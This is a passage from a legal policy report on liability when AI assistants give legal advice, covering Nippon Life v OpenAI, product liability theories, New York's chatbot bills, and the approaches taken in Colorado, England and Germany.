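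The remedies may explain the choice of the Attorney Act. As published by the Illinois General Assembly, it allows actual damages, court orders and a civil penalty of up to $5,000, which goes to the Illinois Equal Justice Foundation. The Illinois General Assembly's *Corporation Practice of Law Prohibition Act* (2005) makes a violation a petty offence with a maximum fine of $500 and does not provide for damages. It also exempts corporations "organized not for pecuniary profit", so one of the two defendants, the nonprofit OpenAI Foundation, might have claimed the exemption, though the for-profit OpenAI Group could not.

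Relying on the Attorney Act instead of the corporate ban also has drawbacks for Nippon. OpenAI can argue that the act is meant for individuals. The act also provides for a complaint in a state circuit court, but Nippon sued in federal court. The corporate ban expressly covers furnishing "legal advice", so Nippon could have used it to avoid some of the argument about whether a company can practise law.

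The case was still pending on October 9, 2026. A ruling on OpenAI's motion would decide whether Nippon's claims can go forward, but it would not determine whether Nippon's account is true.

### Treating the assistant as a defective product

Stanford Law School's *Designed to Cross* argues that Nippon should have relied on product liability. On this view, a court would ask whether OpenAI could have foreseen the harm and prevented it with a reasonable alternative design, such as refusing to draw legal conclusions about a particular person's case. The court wouldn't need to decide whether software can practise law. Ruling on the design rather than on a single reply would also cover the next system and avoid inviting a lawsuit over every conversation. A manufacturer generally can't escape liability for a dangerous design with a disclaimer.

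The argument has factual problems. The article says that OpenAI advertised ChatGPT's success on the bar exam, and that Nippon's complaint says this contributed directly to Dela Torre's belief that ChatGPT could act as her lawyer. The complaint mentions the exam score only to add that ChatGPT has no licence. The article also faults ChatGPT for drafting motions without the information that the court had dismissed the case with prejudice. But Nippon alleges that Dela Torre told ChatGPT the case was closed and uploaded her lawyer's letter about it. If so, ChatGPT had the information it needed, and a warning about missing facts would have changed little.

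Product liability law also limits recovery for financial losses. In *Architectural Negligence*, Stanford Law School points to two verdicts against Meta in March 2026 as a model. New Mexico won $375 million in civil penalties over child safety claims, and a day later a California jury awarded $6 million after finding that Meta and YouTube had negligently designed their platforms. The California jury found harm to a person's mental health, whereas a lost deposit or an insurer's legal bill is a financial loss. No court had applied product liability to a language model's legal answers when *Designed to Cross* appeared.

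A design standard could still encourage accuracy if a court accepted that asking which state the user is in was a reasonable safer design. Asking the Albany tenant would have taken little effort and would probably have prevented the loss.

*Designed to Cross* also warns that users may lose the confidentiality they would have with a lawyer. On February 10, 2026, a federal judge in New York ruled in *United States v. Heppner* that neither attorney-client privilege nor work-product protection covered documents a criminal defendant had made with Claude. The same day, a judge in Michigan ruled in *Warner v. Gilbarco* that a plaintiff's ChatGPT-assisted materials were protected. The difference seems to be that Warner was representing herself, while Heppner had used Claude without his lawyers' direction. The other side in a dispute could therefore use a person's exchanges with an assistant as evidence.

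### What the companies' own rules say

OpenAI's usage policies bar tailored advice that needs a licence, "such as legal or medical advice, without appropriate involvement by a licensed professional", as quoted in AI Law Wiki's *Nippon Life v OpenAI Foundation*. Nippon dates this change to October 29, 2025, and treats it as evidence that OpenAI had known about the problem. *Designed to Cross* dates it to October 2024. Dela Torre allegedly began asking ChatGPT for legal help in January 2025. She was therefore breaking the rule from the start if it dates from October 2024, but had been using ChatGPT for almost ten months before the rule existed if Nippon's date is right.

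Either way, the rule limits what users may do with ChatGPT but doesn't determine how ChatGPT responds. A tenant who asks whether to accept a $400 settlement may be breaking the policy and still get a recommendation. Models in the *Auditing Chatbots* test often did work reserved for lawyers, so written limits on legal advice don't ensure that models refuse to give it.

Anthropic's principles for its models compare an assistant to a friend who has a lawyer's knowledge. That is a more honest description of how people use assistants than a warning not to rely on them, but it also makes it harder for a company to argue that nobody should have relied on the answers.

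### New York's bill, before and after

New York's legislature has considered making deployers liable by statute. Senate Bill S7263 covers chatbots that act as lawyers, doctors or other licensed professionals. Its sponsors rewrote it on May 26, 2026, and much of the published commentary is about the earlier version. The table compares that version with the current one, New York State Senate's *An Act to amend the general business law* (2025).

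| | Original bill | Amended bill |
|---|---|---|
| What it bans | Letting a chatbot give a "substantive response, information, or advice" that would be unlicensed practice if a person gave it | Knowingly letting a chatbot impersonate a licensed professional in a way that would be illegal for a person |
| Who is liable | The business, organization or government body that runs the chatbot | The person or business that runs it, with no mention of government bodies |
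| Who can sue | Anyone with actual damages | The attorney general |
| What they can recover | Damages, plus legal fees for wilful violations | Up to $15,000 a day in penalties, and other remedies |
| Is a notice that the user is talking to a chatbot a defence? | No | No |

The best argument for the original bill is that it would have let people like the Albany tenant recover their losses regardless of any disclaimer. In its *Memorandum in Support* (2026), a committee of the New York State Bar Association backed the bill because chatbots can mislead the public with the kind of advice professionals give. The committee had doubts about the bill's breadth, since it also covered professions such as land surveying and interior design, and recommended starting with the areas where people have the most to lose.

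Oliver Roberts, a lawyer who co-heads a firm's AI practice, argued against the bill in Bloomberg Government's *New York’s Bid to Ban AI Chatbot Legal Advice Has Serious Flaws* (2026). Roberts wrote that the bill was presented as a measure against impersonation but would have penalized companies even if their chatbots openly stated that they weren't lawyers. It also didn't define "substantive" or specify whether a company had to know about the answer to be liable. He thought companies would probably respond by disabling legal help, which would hurt people without lawyers most. In *New York Bill Would Create Private Right of Action Against Chatbot Proprietors*, the law firm Perkins Coie also expected companies to restrict or abandon such chatbots.

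Roberts also objected that the bill exempted developers of models "such as ChatGPT". That is only partly right. Both versions exempt a developer that licenses its technology to someone else, but OpenAI runs ChatGPT itself and would be liable for it. The exemption would matter more for a product like New York City's chatbot. The city would have been liable under the original bill, though Microsoft might not have been, and possibly neither would be liable under the amended one.

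The original bill indirectly gave companies some reason to be accurate. A correct answer could violate it as easily as a wrong one, but a person could sue only for actual damages, which correct answers seldom cause. The amended bill removes that incentive and instead rewards companies for keeping their chatbots from posing as lawyers. An assistant that says it is an AI would probably comply even if it gave the Albany tenant California's deadline.

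This version is much closer to the narrow law against false credentials that Roberts recommended. It also addresses some of the complaints about vagueness, because the company must act "knowingly" and isn't liable if a user deliberately gets around its safeguards. But impersonation is a small part of the problem, because people rely on assistants they know are software, as they did in the experiments where readers knew GPT-4o had written the advice.

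The amended bill went to the Senate Rules Committee on June 5, 2026, according to LegiScan's *NY S07263* (2025). MultiState's *New York Passes Sweeping AI Legislation Targeting Chatbots and Pricing* (2026) reports that lawmakers adjourned in the first week of June. The bill has not become law, and because the two-year session runs through 2026, its sponsors would have to reintroduce it after that.

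Another bill from the same session, S5668, would make companies liable when a chatbot's misleading, incorrect or contradictory information causes financial or other harm, according to *As New York legislature adjourns, the RAISE Act awaits Gov. Hochul’s signature*. It reached the Senate Rules Committee in June 2025. Such a rule would cover the Albany tenant's $600 without creating liability for accurate advice. But it could also expose a company to claims from millions of users over every chatbot mistake, which might again lead the company to refuse all legal questions.

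### Leaving room for legal-help tools

Colorado has a more permissive policy that makes prosecuting legal-help tools a low priority. This lets officials concentrate on people who cheat their clients, and developers can offer help without first settling what counts as advice. But the tools aren't exempt from prosecution, and officials can change their priorities. The policy also wouldn't necessarily protect a company from a private lawsuit like Nippon's, and leniency by itself doesn't give a developer a reason to check the deadlines its tool gives.

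The National Center for State Courts and IAALS, a legal reform institute at the University of Denver, have published proposals for updating the rules themselves. Written rules would give developers more certainty than an enforcement policy but would take longer to adopt. Developers of an assistant available nationwide would still have to deal with different rules in different states.

Such a rule can take the form of a safe harbour, which protects a company from liability if it meets certain conditions. The simplest condition is disclosure, as in the Texas exemption for software that carries a conspicuous notice. A notice costs companies little, and an official can check it at a glance. But the public gains little unless the notice changes with the answer. A state could instead require a scope statement, which would have alerted the Albany tenant.

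*Designed to Cross* proposes a stricter safe harbour with three conditions. The system would have to be built to refuse to give legal conclusions about a particular person's case, and users could not override this. It would have to keep records of how it produced each legal answer. It would also have to tell users what it didn't know, including which jurisdiction and local court rules applied. An outside body would vet the system before release.

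Of the proposals here, this one does the most to encourage stating the jurisdiction. The built-in refusals are harder to defend. They would stop an assistant from telling the Houston tenant that 35 days is more than 30, which is useful and easy to get right. They would also be hard to build, because the software would have to recognize a tailored conclusion, and even human annotators can disagree about what counts as one. The record-keeping condition assumes a lawyer who directs the work and a business-grade confidentiality agreement, neither of which a tenant using an assistant alone has.

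Vetting could reward accuracy if the outside body tested answers against the law of each state. The body would have to repeat the tests after each change in the model or the law. A certificate issued in September 2025 would not have covered New York's new rule for rent-stabilized homes, which took effect that November.

### England and Wales, and Germany

Some countries reserve less legal work for lawyers. In England and Wales, the Legal Services Act 2007 reserves six activities, including appearing in court and conducting litigation. General legal advice isn't one of them, so anyone may give it, paid or unpaid. An assistant there can tell a tenant whether a landlord has missed a deadline and whether to accept an offer, but it would risk breaching the act if it started a court case on the tenant's behalf.

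This avoids punishing correct advice. A person who loses money because of a wrong answer has to rely on negligence and consumer law, where the quality of the answer matters. But nobody has to check an adviser before the harm occurs, and few people will sue over a few hundred pounds.

German law is stricter about advice on individual cases, but it allows some legal software. Users of Smartlaw, a service from the publisher Wolters Kluwer, answer questions, and the software assembles a contract from prepared passages. The Hamburg bar association argued that this was a legal service and needed a licence. Germany's Federal Court of Justice disagreed in 2021. It compared Smartlaw to a book of forms and reasoned that the software followed fixed rules for typical situations and didn't examine a particular customer's case.

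That reasoning may not apply to an assistant that reads a tenant's account of a dispute and recommends a response. Smartlaw's publisher could also have lawyers check every passage in advance against one country's law, which isn't possible for a general assistant's replies.
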